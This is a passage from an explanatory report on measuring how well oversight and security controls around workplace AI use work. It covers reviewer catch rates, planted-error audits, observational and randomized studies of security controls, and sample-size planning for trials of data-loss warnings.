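| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
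| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The radiologists knew they were in a study, and ordinary work may leave less time for each image. But a misclassified X-ray can be harder to spot than a wrong name in a letter, so the percentages don't apply to office work.

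Better AI may make human reviewers less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed résumés using AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. Suppose the error rate of an assistant that drafts letters falls from 4% to 2%, but its reviewers relax and catch only 20% of errors instead of 60%. The share of letters sent with errors stays at 1.6%.

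### Green's critique of human oversight

Many governments rely on human review as their main safeguard. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that human review appears throughout current US policy, from the White House's national framework to state bills, and questions the assumption that it preserves accountability.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, made the most developed case against the assumption that human oversight works. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people can't do what the policies ask of them. He therefore concluded that requiring oversight makes matters worse, because it gives agencies and vendors a false sense of security and lets them avoid responsibility for faulty tools. He proposed that agencies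 be required to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

Part of the problem is lack of time. The Ford School (2025), where Green teaches, quotes him on overseers who have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Giving each reviewer fewer cases might help, but the radiologists' results make it doubtful that more time alone would be enough.

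A reviewer who catches only 40% of errors is still useful to a company with no better safeguard. But adding a reviewer can increase the total number of errors if employees then check their own AI drafts less thoroughly, or if managers buy a weaker tool because a person will look at the output. Green's false-security argument holds only if this loss of care is large. The experiments on reliance support his claim about what people can do, but they don't measure how organizations change their behavior when they add a reviewer.

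Under Local Law 144, a nominal reviewer can help an organization avoid scrutiny. An employer can treat its hiring software as outside the law by saying that its recruiters make the decision and that the software's score is one factor among several. It then needs no bias audit, even if the recruiters follow the score nearly every time.

### Planting errors to measure the reviewer

Airports can measure how often screeners catch threats during ordinary work by using threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was artificial, and the screener looks at the bag again without it. The system records each inserted image as a hit or a miss.

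In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck.

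Around 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images depending on the half-year. More images were needed over time because average scores rose. Once most screeners catch nearly everything, their scores are too similar to tell them apart, and the airport can't tell whether they became more skilled or just learned to recognize the images.

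Buser and colleagues then compared these scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores on the inserted images also did better in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item for each additional standard deviation in score. But they caught a smaller share of the real items (79% on average) than of the inserted images. A planted-error score is therefore useful for comparing reviewers, but it overestimates the share of real errors they catch.

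The company with 1,000 AI-drafted letters could copy the method by putting known errors, such as an invented figure or a wrong contract date, into 50 additional letters and mixing these into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers caught 20 of the 50, the catch rate would be 40%, with the same interval as for the planted leaks, about 28% to 54%.

That makes it possible to estimate from the 98% approval rate how many faulty letters went out. If the 20 real letters that reviewers returned all had errors, and reviewers caught 40% of faulty letters, then 50 letters were faulty and 30 went out. Across the interval for the catch rate, the number that went out would be between 17 and 51. If the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, as at the airport, the true number would be higher.

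Fifty planted errors can measure a team's catch rate but are too few to measure each reviewer's. If ten reviewers split them evenly, each would see only five, and someone with a true catch rate of 40% would miss all five about 8% of the time. Airport screeners each saw an average of 345 inserted images every six months, which few offices could match.

The company also has to count the good letters that reviewers return, because a reviewer who returned everything would have a perfect catch rate. The airport's system couldn't record false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could measure only the screeners' catch rate.

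Planting errors may improve the review as well as measure it. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and airports insert fake threats into X-ray images partly to keep screeners used to finding them. A team that expects planted errors may therefore catch a larger share of errors than a team that doesn't, so the company shouldn't apply one team's catch rate to the other. The software also has to withdraw every letter with a planted error before it reaches a customer, whether or not the reviewers catch the error.

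## Do organizations with more controls suffer fewer incidents?

In raw comparisons, organizations with more security controls usually report more incidents than those with fewer. Much of the reason is probably that firms that attackers target, or have just hit, buy the most controls. Studies that try to correct for this suggest that controls reduce incidents, but by an uncertain amount. The firmest evidence comes from workplace safety, where a regulator's inspections of randomly chosen sites cut injuries by 9.4%. Nobody seems to have compared incidents at organizations with more and fewer controls on AI use. The best-known figures, from IBM, cover only organizations that suffered a breach.

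### Why the raw comparison misleads

Suppose a package of security controls cuts any firm's yearly chance of an incident by a third. Most online retailers have bought it because they are attractive targets, but most small workshops haven't.

| | Chance of an incident without the package | Chance with it | Firms without it | Firms with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers | 90% | 60% | 20 | 80 |
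| Workshops | 15% | 10% | 80 | 20 |

Of the 100 firms with the package, 50 have an incident (48 retailers and 2 workshops), compared with 30 of the 100 without it. The package seems to raise the risk by two-thirds, although it helps every firm that buys it. Accounting for exposure here means comparing retailers only with retailers, which would give the right answer.

Exposure is only part of the problem, because firms also buy controls in response to incidents. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) followed 102 US organizations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020, and 102 others of similar size in the same industries. In 2018, before the attacks, the victims had products in an average of 1.87 of 12 security categories, compared with 2.01 for the others. By 2022, the averages were 4.31 for the victims and 3.59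 for the others. A comparison using only the 2022 data would show that victims had a fifth more coverage, which could be misread as evidence that security products increase the risk of attack.

The 2018 figures don't show that products protect firms, either, since future victims had almost the same coverage as other firms. But 204 firms are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the database records whether a firm has a product, not whether anyone configured it properly.

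Detection is a third source of distortion. A firm that installs software to spot attacks records a larger share of them, so it may report more incidents even while suffering fewer.

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, reviewed the research on cyber harm and found that simple statistics consistently made higher security spending, and even installing updates, look harmful. Once studies accounted for threat and exposure, security became an important factor in explaining which organizations attackers compromised. But Woods and Böhme wrote that the answer to which measures work was still "unavailable based on current evidence" (quoted in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, 2024).

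### When the sign changes: Israeli firms

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt to correct the comparison for ordinary firms. It uses a compulsory survey of 2,500 private businesses that Israel's national statistics bureau ran in 2020 and 2021, with an 81% response rate. The paper analyzes the 993 firms that knew of a government security guide published in June 2017. On average, these firms had 15 of the 20 controls on the survey's list, and 46% had handled a cyberattack in the past year.

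After the researchers adjusted for differences in exposure (revenue, staff numbers, industry, cloud services and online sales), each additional control was still associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident.

They also used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a firm more likely to adopt controls but has no other connection to its incidents, as a substitute for assigning controls by lottery. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 guide, which 384 firms did. Those firms had time to install their controls well before the incidents in the survey, so the controls were less likely to be a reaction to those incidents.

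The survey averages show roughly how the method works. Firms that had implemented the guide had an average of 15.8 controls, 1.1 more than the 14.7 at other firms. Incidents occurred at 42% of the firms that had implemented the guide and 49% of the others, a difference of 7 percentage points. If the extra controls explain the whole difference, each one lowers the risk by about 6 points (7 ÷ 1.1). Also adjusting for exposure reduces this estimate to 4.7 points.

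| Measure of security | Change in the chance of an incident, adjusted for exposure | The same, with the instrument | 95% interval with the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each additional control | +2.3 points | −4.7 points | −10.2 to +0.8 |
| All six basic controls, such as prompt updates and strong passwords | +9.5 points | −37.9 points | −81 to +5 |

Both intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, include zero. Gandal and colleagues report that the six basic controls cut the riskiest firms' chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. This drop is the 38-point estimate in the last row, so it is just as uncertain.

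The instrument also has a weakness that more data wouldn't fix. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation of the guide as a sign of vigilance, and assume that vigilance reduces incidents only by leading firms to adopt more controls. But vigilant firms may also run their controls better. Among firms with all six basic controls, 47% of those that had implemented the guide had an incident, compared with 65% of those that hadn't. The researchers attribute this gap to timing, since the vigilant firms probably installed their controls earlier. If the gap instead reflects better upkeep, a careless firm that bought the same six controls would gain much less. The researchers acknowledge that some firms may have followed the guide in response to an attack, but they calculate that this would make the true benefit larger than their estimate.

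The survey's definition of an incident limits how far the result applies to AI. The definition includes attempted attacks that failed, and only about a tenth of the firms that handled an incident reported any harm. It also requires a malicious attacker, so an employee pasting a customer list into a personal chatbot account would not count.

### Symbolic and substantive security in US hospitals

If maintaining controls matters as much as owning them, a study should separate firms that use their controls from firms that merely have them. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tried to do this for more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Drawing on Meyer and Rowan, they distinguished substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds a technology into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it has the technology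 mainly for appearances.

In one study, researchers measured security by counting technologies such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. They expected hospitals with more of these technologies to suffer fewer breaches, but across the whole sample those hospitals suffered more.

The researchers could not observe which hospitals were symbolic adopters, so they inferred it from the breaches. Their statistical model sorted hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over the nine years. The risk climbed steeply in the group they labeled symbolic and stayed roughly flat after 2006 in the group they labeled substantive.

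To check the labels, the researchers tested whether hospitals that theory predicts will be symbolic adopters fell into the first group. Small, old, for-profit and faith-based hospitals did, as did hospitals in small chains and those that adopted less new technology. Teaching hospitals, which the researchers had also expected to be symbolic adopters, tended to fall into the other group.

This makes the main finding partly circular, because the symbolic group was defined by its rising breaches. The check on hospital characteristics is independent evidence, but a small for-profit hospital may have more breaches because it has fewer IT staff, even if it takes security seriously. The results may also be affected by Angst and colleagues' decision to count every hospital in a chain as breached when the chain suffered a breach. They found 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier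 study using the same sources without that rule found 234.

The symbolic group must also have been small. In the model, symbolic adopters' chance of a breach in 2013 was 38 percentage points higher than other hospitals', but only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. If the model fits that total, symbolic adopters made up at most about 5.5% of hospitals (2.1 ÷ 38). Symbolic adoption therefore can't explain why technology failed to reduce breaches at the rest. Among those hospitals, too, the ones with more security technology started out with more breaches, and the relationship didn't reverse over time.

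The method would be hard to apply to AI. It needs thousands of organizations and years of public breach records, and a leak into a chatbot seldom becomes public. The distinction would be easier to apply, provided researchers observe it directly. They could check whether a company has ever rejected an AI tool through its approval process, or whether its data-loss prevention software covers web browsers, and classify the company before looking at its incidents.

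### What insurance claims show

Insurers have a better outcome measure than most researchers, because a claim means that someone lost money. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* gathers 18 studies of security controls, 11 of them from industry. One is by the insurance broker Marsh, which compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims:

| Control | How many times less likely firms with it were to claim |
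|---|---|
| Hardening (closing off unneeded features and connections) | 5.58 |
| Tight limits on administrator accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops and servers | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | 1.44 |

Other insurers' data show similar patterns. Coalition found that firms running software its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim, and firms with an unpatched critical vulnerability were 33% more likely. These findings can help a company decide what to fix first, especially where engineers can explain why the control should work.

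These are still comparisons between different kinds of firm. Marsh examined each control separately, so a company that trains its staff and also hardens its systems adds to the apparent benefit of both. That may be why training looks so effective here, when the randomized phishing trials found effects of a point or two. General competence can distort the results. In another study in the review, ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom 69% of the time, compared with 81% for those without it. A login check does nothing to restore locked files, so the firms that had it were probably better prepared in other ways.

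Multi-factor authentication itself is a puzzle. It had the weakest association of the eleven controls Marsh tested, but a Microsoft study found that it cut the risk of an account being compromised by 99%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* suggests that companies roll it out inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. The arithmetic of partial coverage supports the first explanation. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, and attackers have a 1% chance a year of breaking into each unprotected one, independently of the others. If multi-factor authentication reduces that chance by 99%, then:

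- with every account protected, the chance of at least one break-in is about 10%;
- with 900 accounts protected, it is about 67%.

A company could report 90% coverage and still lose most of the benefit.

Overall, the review concludes that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control, and that laws requiring particular controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk much.

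That is a problem for schemes that certify a list of controls. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme sets out basic security steps that the government requires firms to follow to win certain contracts. According to the review, Such and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen known software weaknesses against the networks of four imaginary firms. The networks were potentially exposed to 137 of the weaknesses, and the scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those.

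This analysis tests the scheme's design but provides little evidence of how well it works in practice. It assumes that firms install updates promptly, which many don't, and that attackers pick weaknesses at random, when they choose the ones most worth exploiting. Comparing insurance claims by certified and uncertified firms would cover real attacks, but, as with ISO 9001, some firms seek certification because they already care about security, while others need the certificate for a contract.

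### The case that controls work: inspections by lot

The strongest evidence that enforcing rules reduces harm comes from California's workplace safety regulator, which chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but weren't chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% relative to the others, and injury costs fell 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

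Random selection avoids the main concern about Levine and Toffel's earlier ISO 9001 study, in which companies volunteered. When a regulator picks workplaces by lot, the chosen ones are on average as dangerous, well run and honest as the rest, including in ways that nobody thought to measure.

The same inspections could look harmful if workplaces were not chosen at random. Suppose the regulator visits only workplaces that prompt complaints, and these have 20 injuries a year per 1,000 workers, while the rest have 10. Inspections that cut injuries by 9.4% would lower the first group's rate to 18.1, which is still 81% higher than the second group's. A researcher comparing the two groups might conclude that inspections are useless or harmful. Statistical adjustment could fix this only if the researcher knew everything that made the first group more dangerous.

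Safety rules already applied to both groups in California, but only one group was visited by inspectors who could impose fines. The result is good evidence for enforcement and weaker evidence for writing more rules. It suggests that many workplaces had a gap between policy and practice that an inspection could narrow, and that narrowing it reduced harm.

AI rules could have the same kind of gap, but it is easier for an inspector to spot a missing saw guard than to find out that someone pasted a contract into a chatbot last month.

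### What IBM's breach studies can say about AI

The figures that companies most often cite on AI controls and harm come from IBM's annual study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organizations that have suffered a breach. IBM, which sells security products, sponsors the study and analyzes the results. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to examine shadow AI. The 2026 figures below come from IBM's announcement (IBM, 2026) and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), which also gives the earlier cost of shadow AI breaches and the breakdown of policies.

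| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations studied, all with a breach | 600 | 602 |
| Had a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of breaches involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| No AI policy | 41% | 35% |
| AI policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
| AI policy in place | 37% | 32% |

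Every organization in the study had a breach, so the last three rows can't show whether organizations with a policy have fewer breaches. That depends on how common policies are among organizations that had no breach, and IBM didn't study those. If 32% of them have a policy, the same share as in the study, then policies have no connection with breaches. If 50% do, an organization with a policy has about half the odds of a breach. If 20% do, it has nearly twice the odds.

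Even with that missing number, the comparison would have the same problems as the Israeli and hospital data. A breached organization may have written its policy after the breach, just as the ransomware victims bought more security products.

The 2025 report's best-known figure is that breaches cost $670,000 more at organizations with high levels of shadow AI than at those with little or none. This figure does not measure how often breaches happen, and the two groups may differ in other ways that affect cost. In the same report, the average breach cost $10.22 million in the United States and $4.14 million in the United Kingdom. If the share of American organizations were 11 percentage points higher in the group with high shadow AI, and the share of British ones 11 points lower, that alone would produce a gap of about $670,000.

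The size of the gap also depends on the comparison. If each organization contributed one breach, the figures in the table imply that breaches involving shadow AI cost about $240,000 more than other breaches in the 2025 edition and about $700,000 more in the 2026 edition. Ponemon extrapolates these costs rather than taking them from financial records.

The jump from 20% to 43% would be too large to be chance if the two samples of 600 were random, but they weren't, and each edition covers different organizations. More employees may have been using unapproved AI, or more organizations may have learned to look for it after a breach. ComplexDiscovery reports that the researchers think their sample leans toward organizations with more mature security programs.

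The study provides the least evidence about everyday leaks. The 2025 edition covered breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records each, so it would not have included a leak in which a clerk pasted one citizen's health details into a chatbot.

The study allows a comparison within its own sample only for access controls on AI systems, which limit who can use a model or reach its data. In the 2026 edition, 21% of organizations had an incident involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls. Across the whole sample, 60% had none on their AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 51% of the organizations without an AI incident lacked access controls, compared with 92% of those with one.

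That contrast is more informative than anything the study offers on policies, and it makes technical sense, since an intruder can more easily misuse a system that doesn't check who is using it. But the people interviewed already knew how their breach had happened. Someone whose company has just lost data through an AI application is likely to say that its access controls weren't "proper", while someone at a company with identical controls and no such incident may see nothing wrong with them.

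## What study would show that an AI control works?

The clearest evidence would come from an experiment that turns a control on for a randomly chosen half of an organization's teams, then uses the same method in both halves to count how many people still do what the control is meant to prevent. For example, the control could be a warning that pops up when an employee pastes customer data into an AI tool. Detecting a drop from 10% to 7% in the share of staff who do this each month would take about 5,300 employees. Showing that the warning also prevents breaches could take more than 9,000 companies.

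### What to count

Some DLP software already includes such warnings. Palo Alto Networks' *End User Coaching for Enterprise DLP* describes an alert that appears as soon as an employee triggers a data-loss incident. The obvious way to judge the alert is to check whether the software logs fewer incidents after the company turns it on.

*Improve security with instant feedback* (Galbraith, 2024) reports an analysis of this type by Cyberhaven, a company that sells such software. The analysis used data on 3 million workers to compare the 20 days before a warning policy with the 60 days after, and found that risky behavior fell by 73%. Policies that blocked the action reduced risky behavior by 88%. Behavior didn't change at companies that only monitored staff and gave them no feedback.

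The monitor-only companies are a useful comparison, but each company chose its own policy. Some may have switched warnings on after a few bad weeks that would have passed anyway. The study also measured risky behavior by the software's own alerts, so an employee who reacts to a warning by moving to a private phone lowers the count as much as one who stops.

A better test runs the same detection software in both groups and shows the warning in only one. The outcome is the share of staff who sent customer data to an unapproved AI tool in a given month. An attempt counts as sent if the employee clicks past the warning, but not if she cancels.

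The test should count how many people paste data rather than how many pastes they make, because a few heavy users account for much of the activity. If one analyst in the unwarned group pastes 200 customer records in a month, the warning will look effective even if it changed nobody's behavior.

The outcome measure also has to include data that the warning doesn't recognize. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students office-style tasks in a simulated ChatGPT. In a later session, the students did similar tasks with a panel that stopped each message containing names, addresses or Social Security numbers and offered to disguise them. The panel was designed to ignore other sensitive details, such as bank account and insurance numbers.

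Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no concern for privacy. With it, eight disguised at least some of the flagged items, but only one looked for details the panel had missed. Four others noticed such details, or realized there might be some, but did nothing. Ten students are too few to give a reliable rate, and all of them saw the panel in their second session, so practice may explain part of the change. But the pattern suggests people may treat whatever the software doesn't flag as safe to send. A company could check for this with a second, broader detector that runs silently in both groups.

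### The nearest real trial

A US hospital ran an experiment much like this one on a different kind of privacy violation. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 staff at a large academic medical center. A monitoring system had caught them all opening patients' records without permission. The hospital randomly chose 219 of them and emailed them that night to say the system had identified them and that such access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

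Over the seven-month trial, 4 of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The same monitoring system recorded both groups, so the email could lower the count only by changing what people did. The paper calls the trial "nonrandomized", although its methods section describes random selection. One author works at Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

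AI warnings are unlikely to have an effect that large. In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the first, so the email mostly stopped people from returning to a record they had already opened. It also told them that the hospital had caught them, which a pop-up about pasted data may not do. Employees can also use a chatbot on their own phones, which a nurse can't do with hospital records.

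### Who gets the warning

The company should assign the warning by team, because if half of an office sees pop-ups about customer data, the other half will soon hear about them and may change its behavior too. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, recommends assigning whole teams or departments for this reason. Le's other requirements for a field experiment include a main outcome fixed in advance and a follow-up after a stated interval. Staff may learn to click past warnings, so if the results are good after a month, the company should measure again in the third month.

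The analysis should compare everyone in the teams that have the warning with everyone in the other teams, because only people who try to paste customer data see the warning. Similarly, only people who clicked saw the training pages that Hydari and colleagues studied.

The same rule applies to faulty installations. Suppose the warning fails to install on a fifth of the laptops in the warned group, mostly old ones in the sales department. Dropping those laptops would leave the warned group with fewer salespeople than the unwarned group, so the two would no longer be comparable. Keeping them reduces the measured effect from 3 points to 2.4 in the running example, but the comparison stays fair.

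### How many people the test needs

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for comparing two percentages when an experiment assigns whole groups:

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] ÷ (P₁ − P₂)² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The terms are:

- m is the number of people needed in each half of the experiment.
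- P₁ is the share of the unwarned group expected to paste customer data, here 0.10, and P₂ is the share of the warned group, here 0.07.
- 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%.
- 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.
- n is the number of people in a team, here 20.
- ρ (rho) is the within-team correlation, the share of all the variation in behavior that lies between teams, here 0.05.

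Everything before the last bracket gives the number needed if the company could assign people individually, about 1,350 per group. The last bracket is the design effect. Teammates share a manager, deadlines and habits, so 20 people from one team provide less information than 20 people from 20 teams. Here the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which raises the number needed to about 2,640 people, or 132 teams, in each group.

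The answer depends heavily on figures that a company won't know in advance. The monthly violation rates in Netskope's telemetry, 3% of AI users on average and 13% in the worst quarter of organizations, give a rough range:

| Share who paste, without and with the warning | People per group, assigned individually | People per group, in teams of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2.1% | 4,810 | 9,380 |
| 10% and 7% | 1,350 | 2,640 |
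| 13% and 9.1% | 1,010 | 1,970 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 840 |

The first three rows assume the warning stops three in ten of the people who would otherwise paste. The within-team correlation matters as much as this assumption. The main example would need about 1,610 people per group at a correlation of 0.01 and about 3,920 at 0.10. Uneven team sizes increase these numbers further.

Before the test, the company could run the detector everywhere for a month without warnings to learn how common pasting is and how much teams differ. It could then adjust the final comparison for each team's pasting rate during that month, which would make the test more precise.

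The smallest fall that a company with 1,000 employees in 50 teams could detect in the share of staff who paste is from 10% to about 4%. That is enough to test the largest effects vendors claim. If the share fell by 73%, the drop Galbraith reports for risky behavior, about 670 employees would be enough to detect it. To detect a fall from 10% to 7%, six companies with 1,000 employees each could run the same test together, each randomizing its own teams.

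### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before the test starts, the company should write down which result would count as failure. Otherwise someone who wants to keep the warning can usually find an encouraging number, such as a fall in one department.

With 2,640 people per group, the 95% interval around the measured difference would extend about 2.2 percentage points either way. If managers think the interruption is worthwhile only for a fall of at least 3 points, they could commit to the following:

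- If the measured fall is more than 2.2 points, the interval excludes zero and the warning counts as reducing pasting.
- If it is less than 0.8 points, the interval excludes a 3-point fall and the warning has failed.
- Anything in between is undecided, and the company extends the test.

Under these rules, a warning that does nothing would fail about three times in four and count as a success about once in 40. A warning with a true 3-point effect would count as a success four times in five.

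### Checking where the data went instead

The company's logs don't cover private phones, so the test needs a separate check for displacement. On its own systems, the company can count how many people in each group start using a different AI tool or email files to a private address. To find out about private devices, it has to ask people. An anonymous survey of both groups could include the question "In the past month, did you put customer data into an AI tool on your own phone or computer?"

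Suppose the logs show 7% of warned staff and 10% of unwarned staff pasting customer data, while the survey shows 6% and 4%, respectively, doing it on their own devices. If nobody did both, the totals are 13% and 14%, and the apparent benefit of the warning shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.

The survey is less precise than the logs. If half of each group answered, it would measure the difference to within about 2 points, so it could rule out large-scale displacement but not a modest shift. Warned staff may also be less willing to admit the behavior because the pop-up has just reminded them that it is forbidden, which would make the warning look more effective than it is. A list experiment would keep individual answers private but be far too imprecise here.

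### Why one company can't measure breaches

Even a perfect result on pasting would not show whether the company suffers fewer breaches. Suppose 1% of companies have a serious breach through an AI tool each year, and the warning would cut that to 0.5%. A single company could wait ten years and learn almost nothing, because it would have a 90% chance of no breach without the warning and a 95% chance with it.

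The formula gives about 4,700 companies in each group. There is no design effect because each company now counts as one unit. After a year, about 47 companies in one group and 23 in the other would have had a breach. Following companies for five years would reduce the number needed to about 940 per group, but the tools and the attackers would change a lot in that time.

Only insurers and regulators have data on that many companies. Regulators hold the breach reports, and Ho and colleagues cite more than 725 large breaches of health data reported to the US health department in 2023. But a breach register, like IBM's study, covers only organizations that had a breach, whereas insurers' questionnaires and claims records also cover those that did not.

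Large pooled samples exist, but they don't solve the problem of self-selection. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Kweon and colleagues of 7,089 Korean organizations, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. The sample is smaller than the 9,400 organizations needed in this example, and the organizations chose how much to train.

An insurer could avoid self-selection by offering free warning software to a random half of its customers and comparing claims from everyone in each half. But many customers wouldn't install it. If only half did, the expected fall would shrink from 0.5 points to 0.25, and the insurer would need about 21,800 companies per group. Few insurers have that many comparable customers, so several would probably have to pool their data.

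### Rolling the warning out in stages

Some organizations can't withhold a control for long, perhaps because the board has already announced it. They can still learn from the rollout by introducing the control to one team at a time, in random order, until every team has it. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, describe this method as particularly suitable when people expect a measure to do more good than harm, or when an organization can't deliver it to everyone at once.

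A hypothetical company divides its teams into three equal waves and switches the warning on for one wave at a time. AI use is growing, so without the warning the share of staff who paste customer data would rise by 1 percentage point a month in every wave. The warning lowers it by 3 percentage points.

| Warning starts in | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 12% | **10%** | **11%** | **12%** |
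| March | 10% | 11% | **9%** | **10%** |
| April | 9% | 10% | 11% | **9%** |

Months with the warning are in bold. The company-wide average is 10.3% in both January and April, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that the warning did nothing.

Difference-in-differences, which Kreitmeir and Raschky used to study the Italian ChatGPT ban, recovers the real effect. From January to February, the share fell by 2 points in the first wave and rose by 1 point in each of the others, a difference of 3 points. From February to March, it fell by 2 points in the second wave and rose by 1 in the third, which again gives 3. April has no comparison group because every team has the warning by then.

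The calculation assumes parallel trends. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which uses the method to study software projects that adopted an AI coding tool, describes this as the assumption that both groups would on average have followed similar paths without the change. Giving offices the warning in random order makes this plausible. If the company lets its most careful office go first, pasting there may have been falling anyway, and the estimate will wrongly include that difference as an effect of the warning. Comparing the offices over several earlier months can reveal such a problem but can't rule it out.

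Using teams that already have the warning as the comparison can also make a helpful warning look harmful. Suppose the warning's effect on the first wave grows by 4 points in March as people get used to the approved assistant. That wave's share would then fall by 3 points, from 10% to 7%. The newly warned second wave's share would fall by only 2 points, so the comparison would suggest that the warning had raised it by 1 point.

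The traditional regression for staggered rollouts can make this mistake, and economists have developed newer methods that avoid it. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to repeat 1,430 such analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching to a newer method reversed the sign of the estimate in 12% to 15% of comparisons, but only 3% to 4% had both a reversed sign and a statistically significant difference between the estimates. The newer methods were also less precise. A company can avoid most of the problem by comparing newly warned teams only with teams still waiting. Hull's study doesn't test whether trends were parallel, and trends that aren't parallel are the greater danger when managers choose which teams go first.

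In *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) warn that ordinary sample-size formulas don't fit this design, and suggest simulating the rollout on a computer beforehand. They also argue that delaying a measure purely for research is justified only if there is real doubt about its benefit. When a phased rollout is going to happen anyway, randomizing the order takes little extra effort and gives better evidence than most evaluations that don't randomize.

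### What each kind of evidence establishes

Organizations will often have to make do with less than a randomized test. The kinds of evidence they might hold, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed policy | The rule exists and staff confirmed it | Whether anyone read or followed it |
| Completed courses, active software | The control operated | Whether anyone acted differently |
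| Quiz scores, reported awareness | Staff know more, or say they do | Whether they use what they know |
| One measurement of behavior | How common the behavior was at that time | Whether the control affected it |
| Behavior before and after | The behavior changed | What caused the change |
| Difference-in-differences with groups that managers chose | The control's effect, if trends were parallel | Whether they were |
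| Random assignment, with a separately recorded outcome | The control's effect on behavior in that organization | Whether it reduces harm or works elsewhere |
| Random assignment across thousands of organizations, with claims or breaches as the outcome | The control's effect on harm | Whether it holds for newer tools |

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that flagged problems such as invented facts and flattery in chatbot answers. After two weeks, nearly all of the 45 participants, who were frequent chatbot users, reported greater awareness of AI's risks, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used chatbots. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't have shown what caused a change in behavior even if there had been one.

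A study design that ranks high in the table can still produce unsound results. A randomized test that counts the software's own alerts may be worse than a careful before-and-after study that also surveys staff about AI use on their phones.

Strong evidence isn't always necessary. Le borrows from medicine the idea of rating the quality of evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A pop-up that costs little and annoys few people may be worth adopting on weak evidence, but a course that takes an hour from each of 10,000 employees every year needs stronger evidence.

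### What a mid-sized company could measure in a quarter

A company of about 1,000 people could collect four useful numbers in three months:

| Number | How to get it | Likely precision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff sending customer data to unapproved AI tools, with and without the warning | Silent logging for a month, then the warning for a random half of the teams for two months | Detects a fall from 10% to about 4% |
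| Share who did so on any device | Anonymous survey with 400 answers | About 3 points either way, if 10% say yes |
| Share of errors that reviewers of AI output catch | 50 planted errors | About 13 points either way |
| Share of logged leaks that staff also reported | Matching the two lists | 12% to 32%, if staff reported 12 of 60 |

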